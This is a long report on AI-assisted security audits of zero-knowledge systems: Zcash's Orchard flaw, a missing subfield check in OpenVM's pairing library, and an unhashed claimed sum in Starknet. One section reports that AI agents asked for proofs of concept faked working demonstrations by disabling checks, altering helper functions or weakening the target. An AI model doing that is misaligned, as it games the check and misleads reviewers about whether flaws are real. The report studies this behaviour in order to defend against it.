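|---|---|---|
| Older models | Least Authority very probably missed the flaw | Missed it, according to BlockSec, which gives no details |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed it in three runs out of four, according to QuillAudits | Hornby found it |

Two of the table's four entries rest on unsourced statements by security companies. BlockSec does not name the earlier AI audits it refers to, and if it means Least Authority's, the upper right entry should be empty. If all four entries are correct, they suggest that the new model made the discovery possible and that the narrow target made it likely.

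It is also unclear how much expertise it took to choose the target. Wilcox and colleagues describe the target as the Orchard circuit, which almost any security team would put near the top of its list. QuillAudits describes it as the multiplication routine, one component among many, and picking it out in advance would have taken much more insight. A project without a specialist of Hornby's calibre could choose the circuit but perhaps not the routine.

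Researchers could still fill the gaps by giving older models the unrepaired code with narrow instructions. They would need models whose training ended before June 2026, since later ones may have learned about the flaw from published descriptions. Vidoc's results suggest that older models might do fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced Mythos findings in the operating system FreeBSD and the cryptography library Botan, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced one in the operating system OpenBSD. However, a tester who already knows that a flaw exists has an advantage over Hornby in choosing files and wording prompts.

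### The Mythos review

Shielded Labs said when it announced the flaw in early June that Hornby and Anthropic were already helping with the next stage of its security research. On 12 June Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, wrote on X that Anthropic had audited Zcash with Mythos at Shielded Labs' request and had found no other serious bugs in the protocol.

Few details of the review are public. According to *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws*, an article on the news site Yellow, Shielded Labs supplied the prompts and promised to say more later. The article confuses the two network changes of early June, so its account of the review should be read with some caution. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs* lists the code version, the range of changes examined and the model's configuration among the details still to come.

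Without that information, the result is hard to interpret. "The Zcash protocol" might mean the Orchard circuit alone, all the shielded pools, or also the node programs, in which Least Authority had just confirmed 27 issues. The word "serious" leaves room for lesser findings that Wilcox did not mention. It is also unclear which model was used, because Anthropic had been sharing one version of Mythos with selected partners since April and had released newer versions that week. Around the time of Wilcox's post, Anthropic withdrew the newer models from all users because of a US export order, so outsiders could not simply have repeated the work.

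zkSecurity was more forthcoming about its own audit of the repaired code. Its reviewers had one week, concentrated on soundness bugs instead of covering every component evenly, and left out the components for a hash function called SHA-256, which have known serious flaws. They warn readers not to treat an area without findings as free of problems. A reader can therefore see roughly what the audit covered and where to look next.

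The most useful addition to the Mythos review would be the result of a control test that gave the same model the same prompts and the unrepaired Orchard code. If the model found the missing constraint in nine out of ten runs, its failure to find anything else would be fairly reassuring, at least about flaws of that kind, but that failure would mean very little if the model found the constraint in only one run.

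### What a clean report is worth

The value of a clean report depends on how likely a flaw was before the search, how often a search finds a flaw when one exists, and whether repeated searches miss the same flaws. Nobody has measured any of these for Zcash, so the numbers that follow are assumptions to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose that 20% of circuits like Orchard's contain a serious flaw, that one AI run has a 25% chance of finding it, and that human reviewers reject every false alarm. Among 1,000 such circuits, 200 are flawed. One run on each circuit would find 50 of the flaws, and the other 950 circuits would get a clean report, including 150 that are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 16%.

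If further runs are independent, each one catches a quarter of the flawed circuits that the previous runs missed. After four runs about 63 flawed circuits remain among 863 with clean reports, so the chance of a flaw is about 7%. In general, if p is the starting chance of a flaw and d is the chance that one run detects it, then after n independent clean runs the chance of a flaw is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

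But four runs of one model with one set of prompts are unlikely to be independent. If the model overlooks a flaw because it doesn't check where a certain value comes from, it may overlook it every time. In the extreme case, all four runs miss the same flaws and provide no more evidence than one run, so the chance of a flaw stays at about 16%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose the model can find only half of all serious flaws, and has a 50% chance of finding each of those in any one run. A single run then has a 25% chance of finding a given serious flaw. More runs soon catch nearly all the flaws the model can find but none of the others, so the chance that a flaw remains never falls below about 11%.

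| Clean runs | Independent runs | Half of flaws invisible to the model | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| 4 | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| 8 | 2% | 11% | 16% |

The first row of results is the same in all three columns, so a project that has run its AI auditor only once cannot tell which column applies to it.

Vidoc Security's replication gives reason to doubt that using a different company's model is enough to make results independent. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from competing companies, yet they had the same degree of success on four of the five flaws. Both reproduced two of them, and both only partly reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. Five cases are too few to estimate anything. Some flaws may be hard for every model, but for this calculation that has the same effect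 as a shared blind spot.

Limiting an audit to a narrower target may help more than using another model. If a run confined to one routine had a 90% chance of finding a flaw there, one clean run would cut a 20% chance of a flaw in that routine to about 2%. Matching that would take eight independent broad runs. The narrow run gives no assurance about other routines, so a team would have to identify every part of the code that matters and repeat the run for each.

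The starting estimate of the chance of another flaw matters too, and for Zcash in June 2026 people could reasonably disagree about it. The Orchard flaw was serious and had survived years of expert attention, which was a reason to expect others. But it had now been fixed, and many people were looking for more. Four independent clean runs would lower a starting estimate of 50% to 24%, and one of 5% to below 2%.

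A 25% chance of detection per run is much more useful to someone who wants to find a flaw than to someone who wants to rule one out. Four independent runs find an existing flaw 68% of the time, and ten find it 94% of the time. Attackers can repeat runs too, and one reader of Shielded Labs' announcement worried that a hostile government's hackers might use the next model to find the next bug first. Least Authority recommends repeating AI audits after major upgrades and whenever better models appear. Code changes alone justify another audit because a clean report covers only the version that the auditors saw. At Starknet, another blockchain project, a flaw entered the code after an audit.

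AI can also help auditors by building analysis tools, an approach that depends less on guesses about detection rates. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a zkVM with its own programming language and very few tools for analysing it. Over six months, AI agents built the missing tools, including a program that searches code for suspicious patterns and a Lean model of how the machine executes instructions. The tools revealed that the code never validated a value supplied by the prover. A dishonest prover could have used this flaw to forge signatures and steal from account holders.

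The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library behave correctly. Unlike an AI search that finds no bugs, such a proof covers every input, though its guarantee depends on the formal model and specification being right.

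## OpenVM: a flaw in a library outside the proved constraints

OpenVM is a zkVM developed by the company Axiom. In February 2026 Axiom announced machine-checked Lean proofs that the constraints of OpenVM's processor are correct. Three months later, OpenVM's developers were fixing a critical flaw that an AI auditor had found in one of its libraries. The flaw did not contradict the proofs, because it was in code that runs on the processor, which the proofs do not cover.

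### The layers of a zkVM

Before a zkVM can run a program, a compiler translates the program into instructions for a standard processor design. OpenVM uses an open design called RISC-V. The zkVM then records each step of the run and proves that the record satisfies the processor's constraints. As Kolozyan and colleagues explain, zkVM developers divide these constraints into groups of equations called chips. One chip might handle addition and another memory, and a further argument has to link the chips so that they all describe the same run.

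Hashing and some other operations would take too many instructions this way, so zkVMs have special-purpose circuits for them, often called precompiles. Guest libraries are ready-made code that a program can call. "Guest" means the code runs inside the zkVM, like the program itself.

| Layer | What it does | Machine-checked proofs for OpenVM |
|---|---|---|
| Processor constraints | Enforce the rules of each instruction | All 45 instructions, February 2026 |
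| Linking argument | Ties the chips into one run | Assumed |
| Special-purpose circuits | Speed up costly operations such as hashing | Two hash functions, summer 2026 |
| Guest libraries | Supply routines for programs to call | Pairing library not covered |
| User's program | Computes what the user wants proved | Left to the user |

Unlike a processor flaw, a library flaw affects only programs that call the library. For those programs the damage can be just as bad, because the verifier receives a valid proof that the program ran, with no sign that the output may be wrong.

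### What the Lean proofs established

Sun announced the proofs on 10 February 2026 in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*. Sun co-founded Axiom, which worked with the research group Nethermind under a grant from the Ethereum Foundation. The proofs compare OpenVM's constraints for all 45 instructions with the official RISC-V specification. The work uncovered no circuit bugs, which Sun credits to earlier security efforts.

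Earlier audits had missed at least one flaw in OpenVM's constraints. Axiom recommended OpenVM for production in March 2025, after an internal audit and a competitive audit run by the security company Cantina, according to *Releasing OpenVM to Production* (Sun, 2025). Little more than a month later, OpenVM's release note *v1.1.0* (2025) disclosed a bug in the constraints for AUIPC, an instruction that computes addresses. AUIPC is one of the 45 instructions in OpenVM's proof repository, so the proofs now cover it.

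Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes the method. A tool copies the constraints from OpenVM's source code into Lean, and the researchers then prove for each instruction that any row of values satisfying the constraints changes the processor's state exactly as the specification requires. This includes rows invented by a dishonest prover, so the proofs rule out missing constraints that tests with an honest prover cannot reveal.

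Each theorem concerns one chip, but chips depend on one another's results, which they exchange through shared lists of entries called buses. A chip that has computed 3 + 4 writes the entry (3, 4, 7), which counts as +1, and a chip that needs the sum reads the same entry, which counts as −1. The bus balances if the counts for each entry add up to zero. A chip that read (3, 4, 8) would leave an uncancelled −1, because no correct adder writes that entry.

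Every instruction reads an entry with the program's current position and a time, and writes one with the next position and a later time. Nethermind proves that if the bus balances, these pairs form a single chain from the start of the run to the end. The same reasoning gives each memory address one consistent history. The theorems also require the number of entries to stay below the prime used in the circuit's arithmetic. With a prime of 7, for example, seven unmatched reads would add up to −7, which equals 0 in that arithmetic.

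OpenVM's proofs do not show that the buses balance. A cryptographic argument is supposed to guarantee this during each run, and Kolozyan and colleagues list the argument's soundness among the proofs' assumptions.

Assumptions can also hide a bug within the proved layer. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, examined similar Lean proofs for SP1, another zkVM. One RISC-V jump instruction must clear the last binary digit of its target address, but SP1's circuit left out this step. The instruction's theorem assumed that the target was already a multiple of 4, so it excluded every case in which the step matters. The omission makes the circuit reject valid runs, so honest tests could find it, and a standard RISC-V test suite did. Compilers almost never produce addresses that need this step, so the practical effect may be small.

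### The unchecked hint in the pairing library

OpenVM's flaw was in `openvm-pairing`, a guest library for pairings. A pairing is a function that combines points from elliptic curves, and programs use it to verify digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. The program usually checks whether a product of several pairings equals 1. A wrong result could make it accept a forged signature or, in a bridge between two blockchains, a transfer that never took place.

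*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) explains that the calculation has two stages. The first produces a number f, and the second raises f to a very large power h and tests whether the result is 1. The second stage takes too much computation to prove directly. But fʰ equals 1 exactly when f is the r-th power of some number c, where r is much smaller than h. The prover can therefore find c outside the proof and supply it as a hint, and the program only has to confirm that cʳ = f.

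A smaller example uses arithmetic modulo 13, where a nonzero number is a cube exactly when its fourth power is 1. To show that 5 passes this test, a prover can supply the hint 7, because 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 5. The number 2 fails the test because 2⁴ = 16, which leaves a remainder of 3. No cube leaves a remainder of 2, so a dishonest prover has no valid hint to supply. The program does not have to trust the hint as long as it checks everything that the shortcut requires.

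OpenVM used a faster version from a paper by Novakovic and Eagen, which needs a second hint, called the scaling factor. This factor must belong to a subfield, a smaller number system inside the one used for the calculation, as the real numbers are inside the complex numbers. The library checked that c was not zero but never checked that the scaling factor was in the subfield, so the shortcut could succeed when the true answer was no. The library ran the full calculation only when the shortcut failed.

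The fix is small. The library stores each of these numbers as six coefficients, and a number is in the required subfield when three of them are zero. Version 1.6.0 rejects any scaling factor that fails this test. As with Orchard, the published design was sound, but the code left out one of its conditions.

The official vulnerability record, the CVE Program's *openvm-pairing pairing check missing proper subfield check on scaling factor* (2026), lists every version before 1.6.0 as affected, including 1.5.0, which Axiom released with the Lean proofs. The record rates the flaw "high", at 8.7 out of 10, while Chaliasos and Pham report that OpenVM's maintainers called it critical. As far as they know, all of OpenVM's partners have upgraded.

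The discovery does not invalidate the Lean theorems. They establish that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, and it did so here, but the library's instructions lacked a test. Even a complete proof of the zkVM would not have exposed the problem. Kolozyan and colleagues treat the correctness of guest programs as a mostly separate task, because a zkVM has to be able to prove any program, including a faulty one.

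### RISC Zero and the reach of processor proofs

RISC Zero, another zkVM, had a flaw (CVE-2025-52484) in its core circuit, the equivalent of the layer that OpenVM's proofs cover. A program may name the same register, a small storage slot in the processor, as both inputs of an instruction, for example to divide a number by itself. The two inputs must then be equal. According to Cantina, RISC Zero's circuit lacked a constraint to enforce this for certain instructions, so a prover could supply two different values for one register. This put any application that relied on RISC Zero's proofs at risk.

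Proofs like OpenVM's should exclude such a flaw, but the theorems about single instructions would not be enough. As Nethermind describes them, these theorems assume that the values in a row match the processor's registers. A forged row with two different values for one register breaks that assumption, so the theorems would not apply to it. The result about memory rules out such rows, because OpenVM treats registers as a kind of memory and each one must have a single consistent history. A project that proved every instruction correct but proved nothing about memory could therefore still have RISC Zero's flaw.

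Axiom has since extended its proofs to the special-purpose circuits for two widely used hash functions, Keccak and SHA-2. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote these proofs, but people still had to review the specifications and the extraction of the constraints. Such circuits are worth verifying because they can contain critical bugs. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, Nethermind found one while trying to verify a Keccak circuit belonging to Scroll, a blockchain project.

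The new theorems do not cover the pairing library either. Covering it would require a theorem that if the routine accepts, the product of the pairings is 1, whatever hints the prover supplied. An attempt to prove this for the old code would have failed at the scaling factor, because the mathematics behind the shortcut requires a condition that the code did not enforce.

### Successive searches with AI

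zkSecurity began scanning OpenVM around March 2026. Chaliasos and Pham describe three stages:

| Search | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, then instructions written by the firm's experts | Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 | Valid observations, none exploitable |
| The same, repeated when new models came out | Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 | Valid observations, none exploitable |
| zkao, the firm's own AI auditor | Not stated | Many findings, including the pairing flaw |

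The models in the first two stages described the code accurately but misjudged its consequences. They labelled several findings critical or high, but the firm's staff downgraded all of them to "informative", the category for issues that don't need urgent repair.

zkao ran for more than nine and a half hours. The staff did not have time to study every finding in depth, but the pairing flaw stood out on a quick pass. zkao had supplied a detailed report and a minimal proof of concept, so a brief manual check was enough for the firm to contact OpenVM's team. People then confirmed that the flaw was exploitable, worked out which projects it could affect and handled the disclosure. The other findings did not get the same attention, so they may have included real flaws that nobody recognised.

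Chaliasos and Pham think the first searches failed because a zkVM is hard to divide among agents. In an ordinary cryptography library, each agent can take one folder and list its bugs. In a zkVM, two modules that are each secure can be insecure together, so an agent also has to report what its module assumes about the others. A short report may leave out the detail that matters, and a long one overloads the agent that combines the reports. They regard zkao's success as confirmation of this explanation.

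However, the pairing flaw is not a very good test of that explanation. The missing check belonged in a short routine within one library, and the knowledge needed to notice its absence was in a published paper, not in a distant module. zkao found the flaw by going back and forth between the code and the academic literature. An ordinary agent given the library and the paper might have found it too. zkao also differed from the earlier searches in its instructions, in how its agents shared information, and probably in running time, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

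zkSecurity has a commercial interest in the result, because it launched zkao as a product in February 2026 and the article invites readers to get in touch about it. The firm also works for OpenVM's developers. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) records that two consultants began a two-week review on 18 May, three days after someone reserved the number for the pairing flaw in the public vulnerability register. The maintainers' confirmation and the published repair are good evidence that the flaw was real. Only zkSecurity's own account supports the claim that ordinary models could not find it.

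### Strengths and blind spots in other libraries

The firm ran similar searches on two ordinary cryptography libraries. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven confirmed flaws in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare. Models with expert-written instructions found six, and zkao found the seventh. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) covers bron-crypto, a library for sharing control of a secret key among several parties. One company's model searched for flaws and another's checked its findings, which produced 30 findings. The article describes four, and the maintainers fixed the rest before zkSecurity had time to validate them.

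For each confirmed flaw, the firm published the AI's severity rating beside the maintainers' own:

| Library | Flaw | AI's rating | Maintainers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCL | Rounding error when splitting an RSA key | Critical | Low |
| CIRCL | Prover controls a security setting | High | Low |
| CIRCL | Batch signature check does not require different messages | Medium | High |
| CIRCL | Positive and negative numbers confused in a proof | High | Low |
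| CIRCL | Wrong operator in a key validation | Medium | Medium |
| CIRCL | 64-bit integers too small for a key calculation | High | Medium |
| CIRCL | Access rules fail in an encryption scheme | Critical | Critical |
| bron-crypto | Swapped values corrupt stored key shares | Critical | High |
| bron-crypto | Hash function discards earlier input | High | Low |
| bron-crypto | Test for valid curve points gives the opposite answer | High | Medium |
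| bron-crypto | Test for zero actually tests for one | Low | Low |
| OpenVM | Missing subfield check | Critical | Critical |

The AI rated seven of the twelve flaws as more severe than the maintainers did, and one as less severe. zkSecurity suggests that a model reading a library cannot see the programs that use it and so assumes the worst. A flaw's severity depends partly on how those programs use the library. The inverted test in bron-crypto accepted invalid points, which can expose a private key, but the library's own protocols never called the test, so only outside programs were at risk. A team that repaired flaws in the AI's order would have fixed the rounding error in CIRCL before the flaw in the batch signature check, which Cloudflare considered much more serious.

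Most of these flaws are local mistakes that a reader can recognise by comparing a few lines with their stated purpose. zkSecurity calls the four in bron-crypto essentially typos that older models could find. In its first experiment, in 2025, the firm built SnarkSentinel, the forerunner of zkao, to examine circuits written in the Circom language, and ran it on real projects just after its staff had audited them. According to zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt*, the tool was very good at finding minor, familiar errors and at comparing a specification with its implementation. The pairing flaw, a difference between a paper and some code, is the kind of error that such a comparison can reveal.

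SnarkSentinel did much worse on the critical flaws the auditors had found. It often pointed towards one and then reported something unrelated. It identified another correctly but rated it minor. It dismissed a third because it relied on the developers' claim in the project's documentation that 2048-bit numbers are too hard to factor, which is false for some of them.

The tool did find a serious missing constraint in a public library for Merkle trees, which let a prover show that an item belongs to a large set. The circuit never required certain values to be 0 or 1, so a prover could claim membership for an item that was not in the set. The tool did not identify how serious this was, and an auditor had to work it out. The library's maintainers already knew of the problem and had fixed it in a later version.

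In the 2025 experiment, every run seemed to produce different bugs. By July 2026, zkSecurity had found that repeated runs with one model and similar prompts settle on roughly the same set of bugs, so more attempts add little after the first few. This suggests that a model consistently misses some flaws, which would also limit repeated audits of Zcash, but zkSecurity has not published counts that would show how many flaws its models never find.

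The number of false reports is also unclear. zkSecurity wrote in 2025 that false reports were by far its biggest problem and that sorting them took more time than any other part of the research. In its 2026 articles, it mentions "many" candidate findings for CIRCL and OpenVM but gives no total. The series covers only confirmed bugs, so it cannot show how often such a search finds nothing useful.

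### When a proof of concept misleads

To check a written report of a flaw, a reader has to follow an argument through unfamiliar code. A proof of concept can save much of that work because the reader can run it. If it fails, the report is probably wrong or incomplete, and if it succeeds, something has gone wrong in the software. A quick check of the pairing flaw was enough partly because the flaw came with a minimal demonstration.

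zkSecurity therefore tried to automate the sorting by asking a model to turn each of its own reports into a working proof of concept. SnarkSentinel had often got stuck at this step when the flaw involved cryptography. The newer models had the opposite problem, and produced demonstrations that ran successfully even when the flaw was not real. Chaliasos and Pham found that these relied on disabled checks, altered helper functions, simulated data and hidden assumptions. Checking the demonstrations took longer than assessing the original reports.

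PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) describes the same behaviour in other security work. An agent asked to prove that a flaw is exploitable may change the target's configuration or use information that an attacker would not have. The result then demonstrates a weakness in a setup the agent created. The agent was told to produce a working demonstration, and weakening the target is often the easiest way to do that.

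This reduces the value of a successful demonstration. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 100 reported flaws are real, and that a model produces a working demonstration for all 5 and for 60 of the 95 false ones. A report with a working demonstration then has a 5 in 65 chance of being right, or about 8%, compared with 5% before the demonstration was run. If only 2 of the false reports had working demonstrations, the chance would be 5 in 7, or about 71%.

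PentesterLab recommends enforcing the attacker's starting position outside the prompt and reproducing every successful exploit from there. This is fairly easy in principle for zero-knowledge systems, because the verifier is a separate program the agent doesn't need to touch. A reviewer can ask for a proof of a false statement and run it through an untouched copy of the official verifier. Lean's comparator protects theorem statements in a similar way. For a library flaw like OpenVM's, the reviewer also has to compile the guest program with the original library, because an agent that removed a check from the library could get a valid proof that the altered program ran.

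## Starknet: a flaw introduced after the audit

Axiom, the company behind OpenVM, built an AI auditor to search OpenVM for soundness flaws. In June 2026 it tried the auditor on another company's code, the proof system of the blockchain Starknet. The auditor forged a proof of a false statement, and Starknet's unmodified verifiers accepted it. Axiom was initially wrong about how long the flaw had existed, and published a correction in August.

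Starknet runs transactions on its own network and settles them on Ethereum, a larger blockchain. Ethereum relies on a proof that Starknet followed its rules instead of rerunning the transactions. Users held about $400 million in assets on Starknet in early July, according to Sun (2026) in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*. The company StarkWare develops the proof system, called S-two, as well as `stwo-cairo`, which applies S-two to programs written for a virtual processor called Cairo.

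### Random challenges from a hash

Many proof systems are first designed as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random number called a challenge, and the prover must give an answer consistent with both. A dishonest prover who could predict the challenge could choose false values that would pass the verifier's check.

On a blockchain, no live verifier sends the challenge, so the Fiat–Shamir method derives it by hashing the transcript, which is everything the prover has sent so far. Nobody can predict a hash without computing it, and changing any input changes the result, so a prover who alters a committed value gets a new challenge and has to start again.

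This protects only the values in the transcript. If the code leaves out a value that affects one of the verifier's checks, the prover can compute the challenge first and choose the value afterwards. To prevent this, the hash must include every public value in the statement and every public value computed in the proof, according to Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022).

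### Sums that have to cancel

The components of `stwo-cairo`, like OpenVM's chips, use one another's results, and a lookup argument checks that these results match. zkSecurity's *Audit of the Stwo-Cairo Verifier* (2025) describes LogUp, the version that S-two uses. To compare two lists, LogUp takes a random challenge X, turns each entry a into the fraction 1/(X − a), and adds up the fractions for each list. The totals are always equal if the lists have the same entries and almost never equal otherwise.

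If X is 11, the lists (4, 7) and (6, 6) give totals of 1/7 + 1/4, or about 0.393, and 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.4, so the check detects the difference. But if X is 10, both totals are 1/2. A prover who knew in advance that X would be 10 could pass off one list as the other. The challenge, X, therefore has to come after the prover has committed to the lists, and S-two draws it from roughly 2¹²⁴ possible values.

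The prover supplies a claimed sum for each component. As on OpenVM's buses, matching entries cancel, so the verifier requires the claimed sums to add up to zero. Suppose an honest run gives 5, −3 and −2. If the prover falsifies one step, the first sum might become 6, making the total 1. The prover could hide this by changing −2 to −3. To prevent that, the verifier checks each claimed sum against its component's table. This check is reliable only if the claimed sum went into the hash before the check's challenges were drawn from it.

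### What the audit and the Lean proofs covered

StarkWare hired zkSecurity for a three-week audit that began on 14 July 2025. The audit covered only the verifier written in Cairo, at a single commit (a saved version of the code), `aef7d09`. Because this verifier is a Cairo program, S-two can prove that it ran correctly, so one proof can confirm many others.

The reviewers found two high-severity flaws that each let a prover manipulate the sums. The code hashed the values in a program's output but not their memory identifiers. It also accepted claimed sums for components that a proof did not use, and no equation constrained those sums. zkSecurity demonstrated the second flaw by forging a proof of a wrong output. All the optional components had this flaw except one memory component, where the code required the list of claimed sums to be as long as the list of tables.

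The report also describes another part of the verifier, where a prover could make the program skip an essential check. A later step would then crash, so the verifier would not accept a false proof. The reviewers considered this protection a coincidence and warned that a refactor, which reorganises code and should leave its behaviour unchanged, could remove it by accident.

StarkWare also had machine-checked proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* describes a proof that if a table of values satisfies S-two's constraints, the Cairo program runs to completion. In March 2026, StarkWare (2026) described its Lean work on the processor's core instructions as nearly complete, and promised "a level of certainty that standard audits simply cannot match". That is a fair description of what Lean offers for the constraints, but the theorem assumes that a satisfying table exists. The cryptographic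 proof system, including the hash, must establish that.

OpenVM's proofs have a similar limit, as do others. In *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, Singh (2026) reports three bugs in the Fiat–Shamir code around formally verified circuits. One of them let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. StarkWare's *S-two Whitepaper* (Carmon, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses the security of the proof system mathematically, but the analysis covers the protocol as written, not the code. zkSecurity had found several places where the code differed from a draft of the whitepaper.

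### The refactor and the forged proof

In June 2026 a refactor of `stwo-cairo` simplified the structure that holds the claimed sums. The refactor dropped the length check that had protected the memory component, and one of that component's claimed sums no longer went into the hash. A dishonest prover could then set this sum to whatever value made the total zero.

Axiom's auditor is a group of AI agents that propose possible flaws, discard false alarms and try to confirm the rest with proofs of concept. Each agent works in an isolated environment with the code and a private database of security issues from Axiom's reviews of OpenVM. The database contains both real flaws and the auditor's past false alarms. Sun considers it critical to include both, because otherwise the auditor would produce a large number of incorrect reports.

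The agents were asked to investigate `stwo-cairo`, with no hint about which part to examine. After finding the unbound sum, the auditor altered the prover so that it gave a wrong answer to a multiplication and adjusted the sum to match. Both the Cairo verifier and a separate one written in Rust accepted the proof. Agents sometimes weaken the target to make an attack work, but here the auditor changed only the prover, which a real attacker could also do. The demonstration also needed less human judgement than zkao's report on OpenVM's pairing library, which people had to validate.

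The result is impressive for a broad search, but the auditor was well prepared for this kind of mistake. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* had described similar omissions in six proof systems in March 2026. One of them, Nexus, was built on StarkWare's own prover, and its verifier added up the claimed sums without hashing them. An older version of SP1 had also left a cumulative sum out of the hash, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Sp1-Recursion-Circuit package*. The discovery is therefore good evidence that the auditor can recognise a known kind of flaw in unfamiliar code, but weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar kinds. Sun does not report how many runs the search took or how many false alarms remained.

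Axiom sent StarkWare the proof of concept and a suggested repair on 5 June. StarkWare soon deployed a fix to the live network and paid a bounty. Sun writes that no user assets were at risk, because only a prover authorised by Starknet can submit proofs. An attacker would have had to control or compromise that prover. This restriction was a second barrier, but it relied on trusting the prover, which a sound proof system makes unnecessary. An application that accepted `stwo-cairo` proofs from anyone would not have had this protection.

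### Axiom's correction

Axiom's article of 27 July stated that the flaw had been present since StarkWare first released the code and that zkSecurity's audit had missed it. After zkSecurity objected, Axiom examined the audited commit and found that the hash had included the claimed sum, and that both the length check and the component's equations had tied that sum to the table. Commit `819c080f` introduced the flaw about eleven months later. Axiom corrected the article, named both commits and thanked zkSecurity.

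The two versions of the story have very different implications:

| | Original account | Corrected account |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the flaw | First public release of the code | Refactor in June 2026 |
| Time until Axiom's report | More than ten months | A few days |
| zkSecurity's audit | Missed a critical flaw | Covered code without the flaw |
| Apparent remedy | Better audits | Further checks when code changes |

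The original account would have made Starknet look like Zcash, where a flaw survived years of expert review until an AI-assisted search found it. Anyone comparing human auditors with AI would have wrongly counted Starknet as a failure by the auditors. The mistake also made Axiom's product look better, although nothing suggests that it was deliberate. Sun does not explain how the mistake arose, so it is unclear whether a person or a model made it first.

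The forged proof could not have prevented this error. It showed that the code of June 2026 accepted a false statement, but it could not show whether the same flaw existed in July 2025. Establishing that requires looking at the old code. Still, a striking demonstration tends to make readers trust the rest of a report, including its claims about who missed the flaw and how long users were exposed.

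The history was fairly easy to check in this case, because zkSecurity's public report identified the memory component as the exception and quoted the length check that protected it. Anyone who compared that passage with Axiom's article would have had good reason to look at the audited commit before blaming the auditors. The correction did not affect the evidence for the flaw itself, which StarkWare had already confirmed and fixed.

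### The same mistake in other systems

Fiat–Shamir omissions were a familiar problem long before AI auditors existed. In 2022 Trail of Bits disclosed a group of them, named Frozen Heart, that affected seven code repositories. Some of the affected developers had followed the paper that introduced Bulletproofs, a widely used proof system, which recommended an insecure hash. The paper was corrected after the disclosure, but the error had been in it for more than four years. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes how the same error turned up a year later in Incognito Chain, a network for private payments.

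Solana, another blockchain, had the problem repeatedly in 2025, in a program that checks proofs about transfers with hidden amounts. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* on the first incident reports that in April a researcher found values missing from the hash, although the program had already been audited. Engineers needed a second patch for a similar problem elsewhere in the code, and three security firms reviewed the patches. In June a different researcher found another missing value. The foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on that incident reports that the flaw could have let an attacker mint unlimited tokens. The foundation knew of no exploitation in either case, and few people were using the feature.

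The June omission was easy to make. In most proofs of this type, the verifier produces the challenges, so developers don't need to hash them. But zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that Solana's proof about transfer fees let the prover supply part of a challenge, which therefore had to be hashed like anything else the prover sends. The fix was one line of code. Solana's developers still disabled the whole program and commissioned a new review. Two consultants spent four weeks on it and found no serious vulnerabilities, according to zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers* (2025).

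OtterSec gives several reasons why the mistake keeps recurring. Academic papers usually describe the live conversation and leave the hashing to whoever writes the code. In a system with several layers, the developers of each layer may assume that another layer hashes a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are under pressure to skip anything that seems safe to omit. Tests with an honest prover do not reveal the omission, just as they do not reveal missing constraints.

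Some libraries reduce the danger by automatically adding every value the prover sends to the verifier into the transcript. This doesn't cover public inputs that reach the verifier by another route. OtterSec found that gap in Binius64, whose design is otherwise built around the transcript.

### Assurance for a particular version

In Starknet's case, unlike these other cases, the safeguard had existed until a later change removed it. zkSecurity's audit was still accurate about commit `aef7d09`, but it could not cover code written the following June. It could not fully cover even the first repaired version, because an audit that finds serious flaws leads to changes, so the code a company then deploys normally differs from the code the auditors read.

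New code also introduced a soundness flaw in SP1. OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) lists the flaw as introduced in version 6.0.0 and fixed in 6.1.0, after someone reported it through a bug bounty programme. A user who knew only that "SP1" had passed a review could not have told whether the review covered their version.

One response is to review changes separately. In its audit of OpenVM 2.0, zkSecurity tied each phase to named commits and devoted one phase to the differences between two versions. This costs much less than a new audit, but the reviewer has to know why the old code was there. Deleting a length check can look like harmless tidying to someone who has not read the report explaining what the check prevented.

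Automated tests can preserve some of that knowledge. Cantina recommends regularly submitting known invalid proofs to a test copy of the system and testing the transcript whenever the code changes. Trail of Bits suggests published test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct results, because a program that leaves a value out of the hash will compute a different challenge. After a refactor, the developers could compare the new challenges with those from the old version. Somebody would have to explain any mismatch, though a legitimate change to the hash could also cause one.

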